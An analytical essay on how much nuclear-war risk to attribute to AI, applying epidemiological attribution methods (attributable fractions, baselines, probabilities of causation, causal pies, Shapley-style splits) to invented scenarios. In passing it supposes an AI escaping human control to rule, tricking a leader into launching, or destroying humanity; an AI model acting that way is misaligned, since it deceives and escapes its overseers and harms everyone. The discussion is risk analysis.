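Writers on AI risk often include such wars. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI and call nuclear instability an underrepresented risk. A year later, with Rendall, they wrote that war was a danger familiar from earlier arms races and that only the loss of control over AI was new. The two descriptions are compatible because AI can trigger war through a mechanism that predates it.

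### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

AI contributes least directly to nuclear war when it helps a smaller war, such as a civil war or a war between regional rivals, grow into a war between great powers. Cheap autonomous drones make it easier for a great power to support one side while denying it, and a rival great power may then support the other. The two powers could end up fighting each other directly if a drone hits the wrong ship, or if a faked video convinces one government that the other has attacked. People make at least three decisions along the way: to join the war, to retaliate and to use nuclear weapons.

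Kempkey and colleagues describe this process with two multiplicative models. Model A follows a particular small war step by step:

great-power wars = rate of small wars × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The involvement rate is the chance that great powers join on opposite sides. The escalation rate is the chance that their involvement creates pressure for a direct clash, and the de-escalation rate is the chance that diplomacy or restraint contains that pressure. The paper presents the result as a probability, but because the first factor is a frequency, the result is better read as the expected number of great-power wars in a given period.

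Kempkey and colleagues judge whether AI raises or lowers each factor but give no values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose there are five small wars in a decade. Great powers join 20% of them, 10% of those escalate, and de-escalation succeeds 90% of the time. The expected number of great-power wars is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If AI raises involvement to 25% and escalation to 12%, and lowers successful de-escalation to 85%, the expected number rises to 0.0225, more than twice as high. The drop in successful de-escalation contributes most to the increase, because it raises the failure rate by half, from 10% to 15%.

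Model B covers the effect of many small wars on relations between great powers:

great-power wars = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

An instability effect of 1 means that small wars don't change the chance of a great-power war, and a higher number means that they raise it. Small wars can raise it by eroding trust and shifting alliances, or by serving as testing grounds for new weapons. With two crises a decade and a 1% chance that each becomes a great-power war, an instability effect of 1.2 gives 0.024 expected wars per decade. If AI raised the effect to 1.5, the figure would be 0.03. AI would be responsible only for the 0.006 increase, because small wars would have had some effect without it.

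In most of these processes, according to Kempkey and colleagues, AI adds pressure to an existing route to nuclear war and weakens its safeguards. They describe AI's role as "constitutive rather than contributory" only in the use of small wars to test AI weapons, which could not happen without AI. They are also less sure that this process raises the risk of great-power war than they are about the others, because cheap drones have so far arguably favoured the defence in Ukraine.

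The strongest evidence against the whole route is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that crisis management succeeded despite constant danger, helped by direct communication, hours to decide, loose ties between patrons and their proxies, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. AI could weaken several of these. Their reply is reasonable, but we can't tell from a record of zero wars how close the safeguards came to failing. Both models also cover events only up to great-power war, so estimating nuclear risk would also require the chance that such a war becomes nuclear.

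### How the three rules compare

| What AI does | Main human decision | But-for test | Last-cause rule | Ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings about nuclear use for its own aims | Building the system and giving it access | AI risk | AI risk, unless it tricks a leader into launching | AI risk |
| Makes an error in warning or advice | Trusting the output and ordering a launch | AI risk, if the older system would not have made the same error | Not AI risk, unless the launch is automatic | Usually AI risk |
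| Makes an arsenal look vulnerable | Launching before the weapons are lost | AI risk, if other weapons would not have caused the same fear | Not AI risk | Divided |
| Worsens rivalry or prompts a preventive war | Attacking first | AI risk for a war over AI itself, uncertain for general rivalry | Not AI risk | Divided |
| Spreads through smaller wars | Joining the war and retaliating | Uncertain, since such wars can escalate without AI | Not AI risk | Usually war risk |

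The but-for test counts far more wars as AI risk than the last-cause rule does, which explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Singer argues that AI will not start a nuclear war but is making humans more likely to start one. Singer gives three reasons: arms races that leave every side feeling less secure, deception and overconfidence that lead to miscalculation, and weapons that shorten the time to decide. Hypersonic gliders that use AI to steer around defences could cut that time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. As Singer uses the word, AI "starts" a war only if it makes the final decision, which matches the last-cause rule. Cotton-Barratt expects many of the same developments but lists nuclear war among the biggest risks associated with AI, alongside misaligned systems and permanent totalitarian rule. The essay even sets aside wars that a misaligned AI starts deliberately,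 on the grounds that they work differently and already get plenty of attention.

Other writers also use "AI risk" broadly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes military escalation among the ways AI could fail, even when no AI system decides to begin a conflict. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke ask whether military AI is a global catastrophic risk in its own right or a contributor to others, which leaves room for both views. They conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term because they cost too much compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. They see a significantly higher potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons.

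SIPRI's researchers ask instead whether AI introduces new risks, exacerbates old ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation. They leave the question open because the answer depends on the kind of AI, the state's nuclear posture and the crisis. The distinction matters for attribution because AI accounts for all of a risk that could not exist without it, but only for the increase in an older risk. Of the five kinds of war, only the one where AI pursues its own aims is clearly new. Preventive war over superintelligence has a new motive, but governments have long attacked rivals whose rise they feared.

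### When the danger of war makes AI less safe

War and the fear of war can also make AI more dangerous. A government that expects to fight may deploy systems before it has tested them properly. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told commanders that adopting AI too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a strategy for using AI on warships and in Marine Corps units repeats this trade-off under the heading "Wartime Approach".

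A race also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. During a war, officials may give AI systems access to secret intelligence or the power to issue commands because they are short of people or need faster decisions. Kempkey and colleagues consider this their most speculative argument. Commanders at war might instead become more cautious, since an unreliable weapon could lose them a battle.

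These effects can cause one another. Suppose one state's progress in AI frightens another, which rushes a poorly tested AI warning system into service, and the system's false alarm starts a war. We could blame the AI error, the fear that led to the hasty deployment, or the AI progress that caused the fear. The first state might also have been investing in AI because of an older quarrel.

For example, suppose that, on an invented scale, old quarrels create 10 points of hostility between two states, and commercial ambition alone would give their AI race an intensity of 10. If each point of racing adds half a point of hostility, and each point of hostility adds half a point of racing, both settle at 20. Half of the hostility comes from the AI race, so we might attribute 10 points to AI. But half of the race exists only because the states are hostile, so we might trace 5 of those 10 points back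 to hostility. Some of that hostility came from AI, so we could keep tracing points back and forth with no natural place to stop.

Attribution that follows the arrows in one direction therefore fails when there is feedback, but we can still calculate what a particular intervention would do. If the AI race had never begun, hostility would be 10. If only the commercial motive disappeared, fear would keep part of the race going and hostility would be about 13.3. These answers differ only because they use different baselines. The effect also depends on when AI is removed. Removing it from the start would prevent all the hostility it caused, while removing it today would leave the distrust and weapons that the race has already produced.

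### Routes that make nuclear war less likely

AI can also prevent wars. The technology that might raise a false alarm could also help leaders tell sooner whether an attack is real and give them more time to decide, as Messmer notes, and it could help verify arms-control treaties. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might reduce misperception, allow states to make binding promises to each other and ease conflicts over scarce resources. It might also make some nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would reduce the pressure to launch early.

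AI might also improve planning. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulated crises with language models. States tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional regional war, well before their own survival was at stake, and their nuclear use often remained limited. Keay thinks such simulations could show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control, but a model's behaviour in an invented crisis is weak evidence of what a president would do.

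A list of wars that AI might cause leaves out the wars it might prevent, because those never happen and so never need to be classified. If AI prevented more wars than it caused, it would be a security factor, and its share of the risk would be negative.

AI can raise the expected risk of nuclear war even when we don't know whether it will help or harm. Cotton-Barratt suggests that, before looking at the details, we might think rapid AI progress equally likely to cut the yearly risk to a tenth or to multiply it by ten. If the risk started at 1% a year, it would become either 0.1% or 10%. The average is 5.05%, about five times the starting risk, because a small risk has much more room to rise than to fall. Cotton-Barratt also expects the dangers to arrive before AI tools for negotiation and inspection are strong and trusted enough to offset them, so AI's share could be positive for some years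 and negative later.

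## Calculating AI's share by comparison with a world without it

To work out how much of the chance of nuclear war exists because of AI, we need two probabilities: the chance of war in the world as it is, and the chance in a world where AI stays at some baseline level and everything else runs its course. AI's attributable share is the gap between them as a fraction of the first:

AI's share = [P(war) − P(war if AI is set to its baseline)] / P(war)

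Epidemiologists use the same formula to attribute disease to its causes. In *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, Webster (2022) applied it to smoking and body weight as causes of 226 diseases.

The second probability has to describe an intervention. A common version of the formula instead uses the risk among people who happen not to be exposed. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) gives this version as the formal definition. In the thousand imagined futures where tension caused both arms races and wars, war broke out in 6% of all futures and in 3.6% of those without a race. This version would give the race a share of (6 − 3.6)/6, or 40%, although stopping it would have prevented no wars. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, warn that heart disease could be attributed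 to visits to the doctor by the same reasoning.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century depends only on whether advanced AI exists and whether the great powers are intense rivals.

| | No intense rivalry | Intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 2% | 8% |
| Advanced AI | 4% | 20% |

In a world with both AI and rivalry, removing AI lowers the chance of war from 20% to 8%, so AI's share is (20 − 8)/20, or 60%. In a world without rivalry, removing AI lowers it from 4% to 2%, so the share is 50%. Any such share therefore depends on the circumstances. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that leads to severe mental disability only if the diet contains enough phenylalanine. Where everyone eats little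 phenylalanine, the gene's share of such disability approaches zero.

The 60% figure also depends on the powers being just as hostile without AI. If AI is one reason for their rivalry, they would be less hostile without it. Suppose that without AI there would be only a 50% chance of intense rivalry. The chance of war would then be halfway between 2% and 8%, which is 5%, and AI's share would be 75%. Ferguson and colleagues include indirect effects of this kind, such as a better diet preventing strokes by lowering blood pressure, and so does the definition here. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below hold rivalry fixed unless stated otherwise.

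### Turning a multiplier into a share

People often express AI's effect as a multiplier, for instance by saying that it doubles the risk. If the chance of war is p without AI and r times p with it, then:

AI's share = (rp − p)/rp = 1 − 1/r

In the example, r is 20/8, or 2.5, which gives 60% again. Because p cancels out, someone who thinks AI raises the chance of war from 0.1% to 0.25% will calculate the same share as someone who thinks it raises the chance from 8% to 20%, even though the first person thinks AI adds 0.15 percentage points of risk and the second thinks it adds 12.

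As the multiplier grows, AI's share of the risk rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Multipliers of 1.2, 2, 5 and 10 give shares of 17%, 50%, 80% and 90%. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AI makes nuclear war 1.2 times or twice as likely therefore differ by 33 percentage points on its share, while two who disagree about whether it makes war five or ten times as likely differ by only 10.

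The formula is exact if r multiplies the chance of war over the whole period. But forecasters may have the yearly risk in mind, in which case the formula is approximately correct only when the chance over the whole period is small. If AI doubles a yearly risk of 0.01%, the chance of at least one war in a century goes from about 1% to about 2%, and AI's share is almost 50%. If it doubles a yearly risk of 1%, the chance over a century goes from 63% to 87%, and AI's share is only 27%, because many of the centuries with a war would have had one without AI.

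### Choosing the world without AI

Like any effect, AI's share of nuclear risk depends on the alternative used for comparison. Greenland (2005) points out in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* that smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. The table compares the same actual risk, 20%, with an invented risk for each of four baselines.

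| Baseline | Chance of war | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 8% | 60% |
| AI frozen at today's level | 12% | 40% |
| Slower progress | 16% | 20% |
| Well-governed AI | 5% | 75% |

The last row gives AI a larger share than the baseline with no AI does, because it assumes a world that is safer than one without AI. In that world, good governance keeps AI out of the uses that cause wars but retains those that prevent them, such as catching false alarms.

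Health researchers also have to choose a baseline. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* lists four kinds: the level of exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone can reach it; a level people can imagine reaching; a level some population has reached; and a level chosen with the cost of reaching it in mind. The lowest-risk level is clearly zero for smoking, but it may not be zero for AI.

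A world with no AI at all is the most familiar baseline and the hardest to describe over a century. Either somebody stops people from building AI with the computers they already have, or computing took a different course decades ago, in which case economies and armed forces would differ in many other ways too. No policy could now produce that world. According to *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries*, a policy can turn smokers into former smokers but not into people who have never smoked. Similarly, governments could halt AI research, but the existing systems and the knowledge of how to build them would remain.

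Research on the global burden of disease distinguishes attributable from avoidable burden. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* defines the attributable burden as the ill health that people would not have today if past exposure had been different, and the avoidable burden as the future ill health that a change now could prevent. Comparing the risk of nuclear war with the risk in a world without AI gives something like the attributable burden, but a government deciding what to do needs to know how much future risk it could prevent.

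Freezing AI at today's level sounds more practical, but armies would go on adopting today's systems for decades, so the danger would keep changing. The freeze would also need enforcing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so each side might suspect the other of cheating. In a world that could verify such a freeze for a century, the great powers would probably be much friendlier than they are in ours, and that would account for some of the fall in risk.

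Slower progress is easier to imagine because governments and companies could bring it about gradually. A ten-year delay may change little over a century, though, so this baseline suits questions about the next decade or two. The well-governed baseline can cover a longer period if someone lists the rules, such as no AI in launch decisions and no AI tracking of submarines. Without such a list, "well-governed" could just mean "AI that causes no wars", and AI's share would then include every war it causes, by definition. Slower progress and a specified set of rules seem the most coherent of the four baselines. "No AI at all" is still useful for looking back at what AI has changed, but it is a poor guide to what anyone could achieve.

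AI's share also depends on how AI is removed. Levine notes that persuading people to eat less, giving them liposuction and subjecting them to a catastrophe might all reduce obesity, but with very different effects on deaths. If rivals removed AI through a treaty that also ended their rivalry, the chance of war in the first example would fall from 20% to 2%, and AI's share would be 90%. If one rival removed it by sabotaging the other's data centres, the added hostility might leave the chance at 14%, making the share 30%.

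A vague definition of AI can inflate the share too. Levine gives the extreme example that being over 15 could count as a risk factor for breast cancer with a share of 100%, which would be no use to doctors. Similarly, if "AI" includes all the software in missiles and radar stations, AI will play a part in almost any modern nuclear war.

### Wars that AI adds and wars in which it plays a part

AI may play a part in more than 60% of nuclear wars even if its share of the risk is 60%. At the rates in the example, out of 1,000 possible centuries with intense rivalry, 200 contain a nuclear war if advanced AI exists, and 80 do if it doesn't. If we assume for now that AI never prevents a war, 120 of those 200 centuries have a war only because of AI, and the other 80 would have had one anyway. But AI may have helped to start the war in some of those 80 as well. For example, an AI system's false alarm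 might start a war in 2050, in a century when a naval blockade would otherwise have started one in 2070.

Greenland and Robins call a case of disease "excess" if it would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. They call it "etiologic", or contributory, if the exposure played any part in causing it, even by making it occur sooner. Contributory cases include every excess case and possibly many others. In the imagined centuries, AI contributes to at least 120 of the 200 wars and perhaps to all of them, so the contributory share is between 60% and 100%.

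Better statistics would not narrow this range. Greenland and Robins imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, among whom 24 develop leukaemia within twenty years, when only 18 would have done so without the exposure. If the radiation caused mutations in six soldiers and did not affect the rest, it contributed to 25% of the cases. If it instead brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, although only the six that occurred in the last five years are excess cases. The totals are the same either way, so we could distinguish the two possibilities only by knowing how radiation causes leukaemia. For nuclear war, we would need to know how each war began and what else was about to happen.

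The attributable share counts only the excess wars, so it is the right measure for estimating how many wars a different policy would prevent, but not for determining whether AI contributed to a particular war.

### The probability that a war needed AI

Once a war has happened, people will want to know whether it would have happened without AI. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. For a war picked at random from the 200, this is the chance that it passes the but-for test.

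Tian and Pearl show that this probability equals 1 − 1/r under two conditions. Nothing may distort the comparison by influencing both the cause and the outcome, as tension did in the thousand futures, and the cause must never prevent the outcome. If the cause sometimes prevents the outcome, the probability is at least 1 − 1/r. In the example, that puts it between 60% and 100%.

To see why, suppose instead that AI prevents war in 30 of the 80 centuries that would have had one without it, perhaps because better warning systems give leaders time to recognize a false alarm.

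| | War without AI | No war without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with AI | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| No war with AI | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The totals are the same as before, so AI's attributable share is still 60%. But 150 of the 200 wars would not have happened without AI, so the probability of necessity is 75%. If AI had prevented all 80 wars that would have happened without it and caused 200 new ones, that probability would be 100%.

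Tian and Pearl add that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness when it more than doubles the risk. They consider this standard cautious because, if nothing distorts the comparison, the probability of necessity must exceed 50%. By that standard, a multiplier above 2 would be enough to hold AI responsible for a war.

A cause can be necessary for most wars without making war likely. In the table, AI causes a war in 150 of the 920 centuries that would otherwise be peaceful, or about 16%. This second figure is the probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the cause would produce the event where it would not otherwise have occurred. In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) calculated both probabilities for the European heatwave of 2003. In their illustrative figures, greenhouse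 gas emissions raised the chance of such a summer from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 125, which gave a probability of necessity of 90% but a probability of sufficiency below 1%. They argue that necessity matters most for assigning blame, while people planning for the future need both.

All of this assumes there is a fact about what would have happened without AI. Sometimes there may not be, for instance if a frightened leader's decision could have gone either way. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that remain a matter of chance. The condition that a cause never prevents the outcome then becomes the condition that it never lowers the outcome's probability. Suppose that every century has a 20% chance of war with AI and an 8% chance without it, and that chance alone decides whether war occurs. If a century that had a war were rerun without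 AI and with fresh luck, it would be peaceful 92% of the time. The probability of necessity would then be 92%, although the attributable share is still 60%.

### Net effects and negative shares

In the table, AI causes 150 wars (its gross effect) and prevents 30, for a net effect of 120. The attributable share uses the net effect. Preventing the 150 wars while keeping AI's protection against the other 30 would cut the total from 200 to 50. This is the 5% chance of war under the well-governed baseline, which is why that baseline attributes 75% of the risk to AI.

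AI can have a small net effect on the risk of nuclear war even if it greatly raises the risk in some ways and lowers it in others. Messmer notes that AI in early-warning systems could do both. If AI caused 100 wars and prevented 99, its share would be close to zero. A reader who saw only that figure might think AI irrelevant to nuclear war, when there would be excellent reason to find out which systems caused wars and which prevented them.

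If AI lowers the chance of war from 8% to 6%, the formula gives it a share of (6 − 8)/6, or −33%. Dividing by the risk without AI gives a clearer result, which is that AI prevents a quarter of the wars that would otherwise happen. Webster thinks small negative shares can sensibly be read as cases prevented but calls large ones meaningless, because the denominator can be arbitrarily small. If AI cut the risk from 8% to 0.8%, for example, its share would be −900%, although it would prevent 90% of the wars.

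Large negative shares distort the average when AI's effect on the risk is uncertain. In the example based on *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, where a yearly risk of 1% was equally likely to become 0.1% or 10%, AI's share is −900% in the first case and 90% in the second. These average −405%, which suggests that AI reduces the risk. But AI raises the expected risk from 1% to 5.05%, so its share of that risk is about 80%. Forecasters should average the probabilities before calculating the share.

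### Wars brought forward

The longer the period, the less the attributable share reflects wars that AI hastens. Greenland and Robins illustrate this with Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies. The disease killed them, so it contributed to every death. Yet all of them would have died of something within 120 years of infection even without rabies, so it caused no excess deaths over that period.

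The same thing happens with nuclear war whenever the yearly risk is high, even though war is not inevitable in the way that death is. Suppose that AI halves the time until every future nuclear war, so that a yearly risk of 1% becomes 2% and the average wait falls from 100 years to 50. AI then contributes to every war, but it accounts for only half of the yearly risk, 27% of the chance of a war within a century and less than 1% of the chance within five centuries. Greenland and Robins do the equivalent calculation for an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat an exposure's share of the yearly rate as the probability that it contributed to a given case.

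A claim about AI and nuclear war needs to specify a period, because the period also affects whether AI looks like a sufficient cause. Hannart and colleagues found that emissions had almost no chance of being enough to produce a heatwave in 2003 specifically. When they considered at least one such heatwave in 200 years, the probability of sufficiency rose to roughly 80% and the probability of necessity fell from 90% to roughly 80%. They assumed an unchanging climate for simplicity, which they admit is unrealistic.

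Some wars would still happen if their first cause were removed, because a second cause would start them. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet killed him, even though he would have died seconds later without it. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, call this pre-emption. They distinguish it from over-determination, in which two sufficient sets of causes are complete at the same moment. For instance, an AI system and an old radar might simultaneously report the same imaginary attack, and either report would be enough to prompt a launch. Removing only the AI would not prevent the war, so the war adds nothing to AI's share. Gatto and Campbell warn that such redundancy can make a real cause look harmless.

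Greenland and Robins's advice about disease, to measure the time lost directly, also applies to wars that AI merely hastens. A war in 2050 instead of 2070 means twenty fewer years of peace. But few nuclear wars are certain to happen eventually. Governments could use the extra twenty years to settle the quarrel, and if they had a one-in-four chance of doing so, then one in four such wars is an excess war, one that would not have happened without AI.

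### When AI ends the contest first

AI could also prevent a nuclear war by making it impossible. Rendall and colleagues consider the possibility that a state with superintelligence gains such a decisive advantage that the world comes under a single ruler. That ruler might be the AI itself if it escapes human control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do most mental work as well as people can. In the model, the winner completely dominates the loser. In an ordinary nuclear standoff, the threat of retaliation protects a state that waits, but the loser of the AGI race can make no such credible threat. If that is right, the two states might fight before the race ends but would have little left to fight with afterwards.

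The share formula counts a war as prevented by AI even if it is averted only because an AI system has already killed the people who would have fought it. Of the 30 prevented wars in the earlier table, perhaps 22 are averted by better warnings and 8 by such killings. An AI certain to destroy humanity in 2040 would eliminate all risk of nuclear war after that year. It is correct to count this as a reduction in the risk of nuclear war, though nobody would call it safety.

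Epidemiologists call this the problem of competing risks, since a person who dies of one disease can't die of another. Greenland recommends following several outcomes together instead of one at a time. Here, that means giving the chances of both nuclear war and an AI catastrophe for each baseline. For example, they might be 20% and 10% with advanced AI, and 8% and zero without it.

Greenland also warns against assuming that people saved from one cause of death are like everyone else. A heavy smoker cured of lung cancer is still unusually likely to have a heart attack. Similarly, the futures in which AI ends the contest are probably those with the fiercest races. If something had stopped the AI but not the hostility, more than the usual 8% of those futures might have ended in nuclear war.

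### A higher estimate is not always a higher risk

Comparing an estimate of nuclear risk made before the recent advances in AI with one made after them doesn't isolate AI's effect, because other things changed in the meantime. Ord's reasons for thinking in 2024 that nuclear risk had grown included the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace after a donor that had provided about 45% of it withdrew. None of these reasons involves AI, which advanced quickly over the same years.

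Greenland illustrates this with Kosovo, which lost its autonomy within Yugoslavia in the late 1980s. The effect of that loss on deaths in 1999 is the difference between the number that occurred and the number that would have occurred had Kosovo kept its autonomy. Comparing 1999 with 1988 measures this effect only if deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 1988 level, and nobody observed whether they would have.

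Estimates can also rise when the risk itself has not changed. Ord's distinction between changing a risk and learning that it was always different applies to both probabilities in the formula. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war at 8% before the spread of military AI and at 20% ten years later. In between, a review of old records shows that pre-AI warning systems were much less reliable than anyone believed, and that the earlier estimate should have been 12%. If nothing but AI changed in those ten years, AI added 8 points rather than 12, and its share is 40% rather than 60%. If AI tools carried out the review, they would have raised the forecaster's estimate by 4 points without making war more likely.

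## When causes interact, shares exceed 100% and must be divided by a rule

In the invented example with advanced AI and intense rivalry, the chance of a nuclear war is 20% and AI's share of that risk is 60%. If the great powers stopped being intense rivals but kept their AI, the chance would fall to 4%, so rivalry's share is 80%. The two shares add up to 140%, but removing both causes would eliminate only 90% of the risk, because a 2% chance of war would remain.

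Both shares are correct. Out of 1,000 possible centuries with AI and intense rivalry, 200 have a nuclear war, and the probabilities in the example fit this mixture:

| What the war needs | Number of wars | Does removing AI prevent it? | Does removing rivalry prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor rivalry | 20 | No | No |
| AI but not rivalry | 20 | Yes | No |
| Rivalry but not AI | 60 | No | Yes |
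| Both AI and rivalry | 100 | Yes | Yes |

Removing AI would prevent 120 of these wars, and removing rivalry would prevent 160. Both totals include the 100 wars that need both causes.

AI and rivalry therefore interact, meaning their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a world with neither, adding AI alone raises the chance of war by 2 percentage points, adding rivalry alone raises it by 6, and adding both raises it by 18. The joint part is the extra 10 points, which arise only when both causes are present.

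### Why several causes can each be fully responsible

Epidemiologists explain such totals with the sufficient-cause model, which Kenneth Rothman introduced to their field in 1976. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions, none of them unnecessary, that together produce an outcome. Each condition is called a component cause. People often draw the set as a pie with one slice per component, and the outcome occurs once the pie is complete.

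The island war needed an AI race, a quarrel over an island, nuclear weapons ready to launch, and a leader who mistook an attack on a radar station for something worse. If any one of these were missing, the war wouldn't happen, so each is responsible for the whole war under the but-for test. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of an electric light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is 100% responsible for the light, which makes 500% in all. The total has no upper limit, because looking more closely at any event reveals more conditions it needed.

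*Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the model to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie held that a cause usually can't produce its effect alone, and that the effect could usually have come about without it. The cause is a necessary part of one set of conditions that together were enough to produce the effect. AI fits this description well, since an AI race alone would not start a nuclear war and a nuclear war could start without one.

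The model also explains why AI's effect depends on its circumstances. Rothman and Greenland (2005) point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that a component cause matters more when the causes it acts with are more common. AI adds 2 percentage points to the chance of war without intense rivalry and 12 with it, so it adds 3 points on average if rivalry has a 10% chance of existing regardless of AI, and 11 points if rivalry has a 90% chance.

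Totals above 100% are common in health research. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe an imaginary group of 1,000 people exposed to both tobacco smoke and asbestos, 35 of whom fall ill. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%). The shares add up to 157% because 21 of the cases need both exposures and are counted twice.

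*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* (Popova, Patra and Rehm, 2009) describes an advantage of this. If a heart attack needs both smoking and lack of exercise, doctors can prevent it by addressing whichever is cheaper or more practical to change. In the nuclear example, governments could likewise eliminate the 10 joint points by dealing with either AI or rivalry.

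Causes can interact even if AI has the same proportional effect everywhere. Suppose AI doubled the chance of war, from 2% to 4% without rivalry and from 8% to 16% with it. AI's share would be 50% and rivalry's 75%, which add up to 125%. The shares can therefore exceed 100% when AI multiplies other dangers.

A total that is too high can also come from a mistake. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) describes two hypothetical hazards that no worker encounters together. One doubles the risk of cancer for 20% of workers, and the other triples it for a different 30%. A standard formula gives shares of 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% together, although removing both hazards would prevent only about 44% of cases. The total is too high because the formula calculates each share as if the other hazard didn't exist, not because the hazards interact. Comparing the actual workforce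 with and without each hazard gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct total. A forecaster would make the same mistake by calculating AI's share as if nothing else could start a nuclear war.

### When either cause would be enough

Shares can also add up to too little under overdetermination, for example when an AI warning system and an old radar raise the same false alarm. Suppose the chance of war is 20% if a state uses either system or both, and 2% if it uses neither. Removing one system leaves the risk unchanged, so each system's share is zero, but removing both would eliminate 90% of the risk.

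*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so by a simple comparison of the world with and without each man, neither made any difference.

Redundancy is more common when different sufficient causes share a component. In one of Gatto and Campbell's illustrations, an exposed person has two complete sets of causes only if three further conditions are all present. If each condition has a 40% chance, 6.4% of exposed people have both sets. If the two sets share a condition, only two further conditions are needed, and the figure rises to 16%. A leader who already expects an attack could be a shared component, because that leader might respond to a false alarm from an AI system or a radar, or to a stray missile. In that case, many of the wars that AI starts would soon have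 started from another cause.

Interaction and overdetermination can partly offset each other. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 centuries either AI or rivalry would be enough to cause a war. For the four probabilities in the example to stay the same, war would have to need only rivalry in 40 centuries, both causes in 120, and only AI in none. The joint part would still be 10 points, because the calculation subtracts the 20 centuries in which either cause is enough from the 120 in which war needs both. The 10 points are therefore a net figure, and the four probabilities aren't enough to work out how much overdetermination there is.

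### Rules for dividing the joint part

Researchers disagree about whether to divide the joint part at all. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate over whether shares may exceed 100%. Krieger (2017) considers it an error to force the causes of health to add up to 100%, and criticises County Health Rankings, an influential American website that assigns 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to medical care and 10% to the physical environment. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued that dividing an outcome among causes that act together reveals nothing about how they work or what an intervention would do.

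The critics are right that no discovery about the island war could show what percentage of it was due to AI. But someone who needs shares that add up to the whole risk has to choose a rule, and the choice greatly affects the shares. The table shows each rule's result for the original example, in percentage points of the 20% risk.

| Rule | AI | Rivalry | Joint part, undivided | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
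| Last cause, if AI came after rivalry | 12 | 6 | – | 2 |
| First cause, if rivalry came before AI | 2 | 16 | – | 2 |
| Equal split | 7 | 11 | – | 2 |
| Sequential removal, AI first | 12 | 6 | – | 2 |
| Sequential removal, rivalry first | 2 | 16 | – | 2 |
| Causal-pie weights | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 11 | – | 2 |

AI therefore accounts for anything from 10% to 60% of the risk, although every row uses the same four probabilities.

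One rule gives the joint part to the last cause to arrive, because it completed the set. "Last" refers to when the cause arose, not to whether a person or a machine made the final decision to launch. If the powers were rivals long before they had AI, this rule gives the 10 points to AI. The opposite rule gives them to rivalry, the first cause, on the grounds that AI would have done much less harm in a friendlier world.

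Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, show what is wrong with assigning credit by order of arrival. A farmer can't move a heavy rock alone, so she calls her wife and they lift it together. This method gives the wife all the credit because she arrived second, though she is no better a worker than the farmer. The order is also often a matter of chance. In the island war, the AI race came before the quarrel, so the last-cause rule would give the joint part to the quarrel, even though AI contributed as much as it would have if the quarrel had come first.

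An **equal split** is the simplest way to ignore order. It gives each cause half of the 10-point joint part, so AI gets 7 points (its own 2 plus 5) and rivalry gets 11 (its own 6 plus 5).

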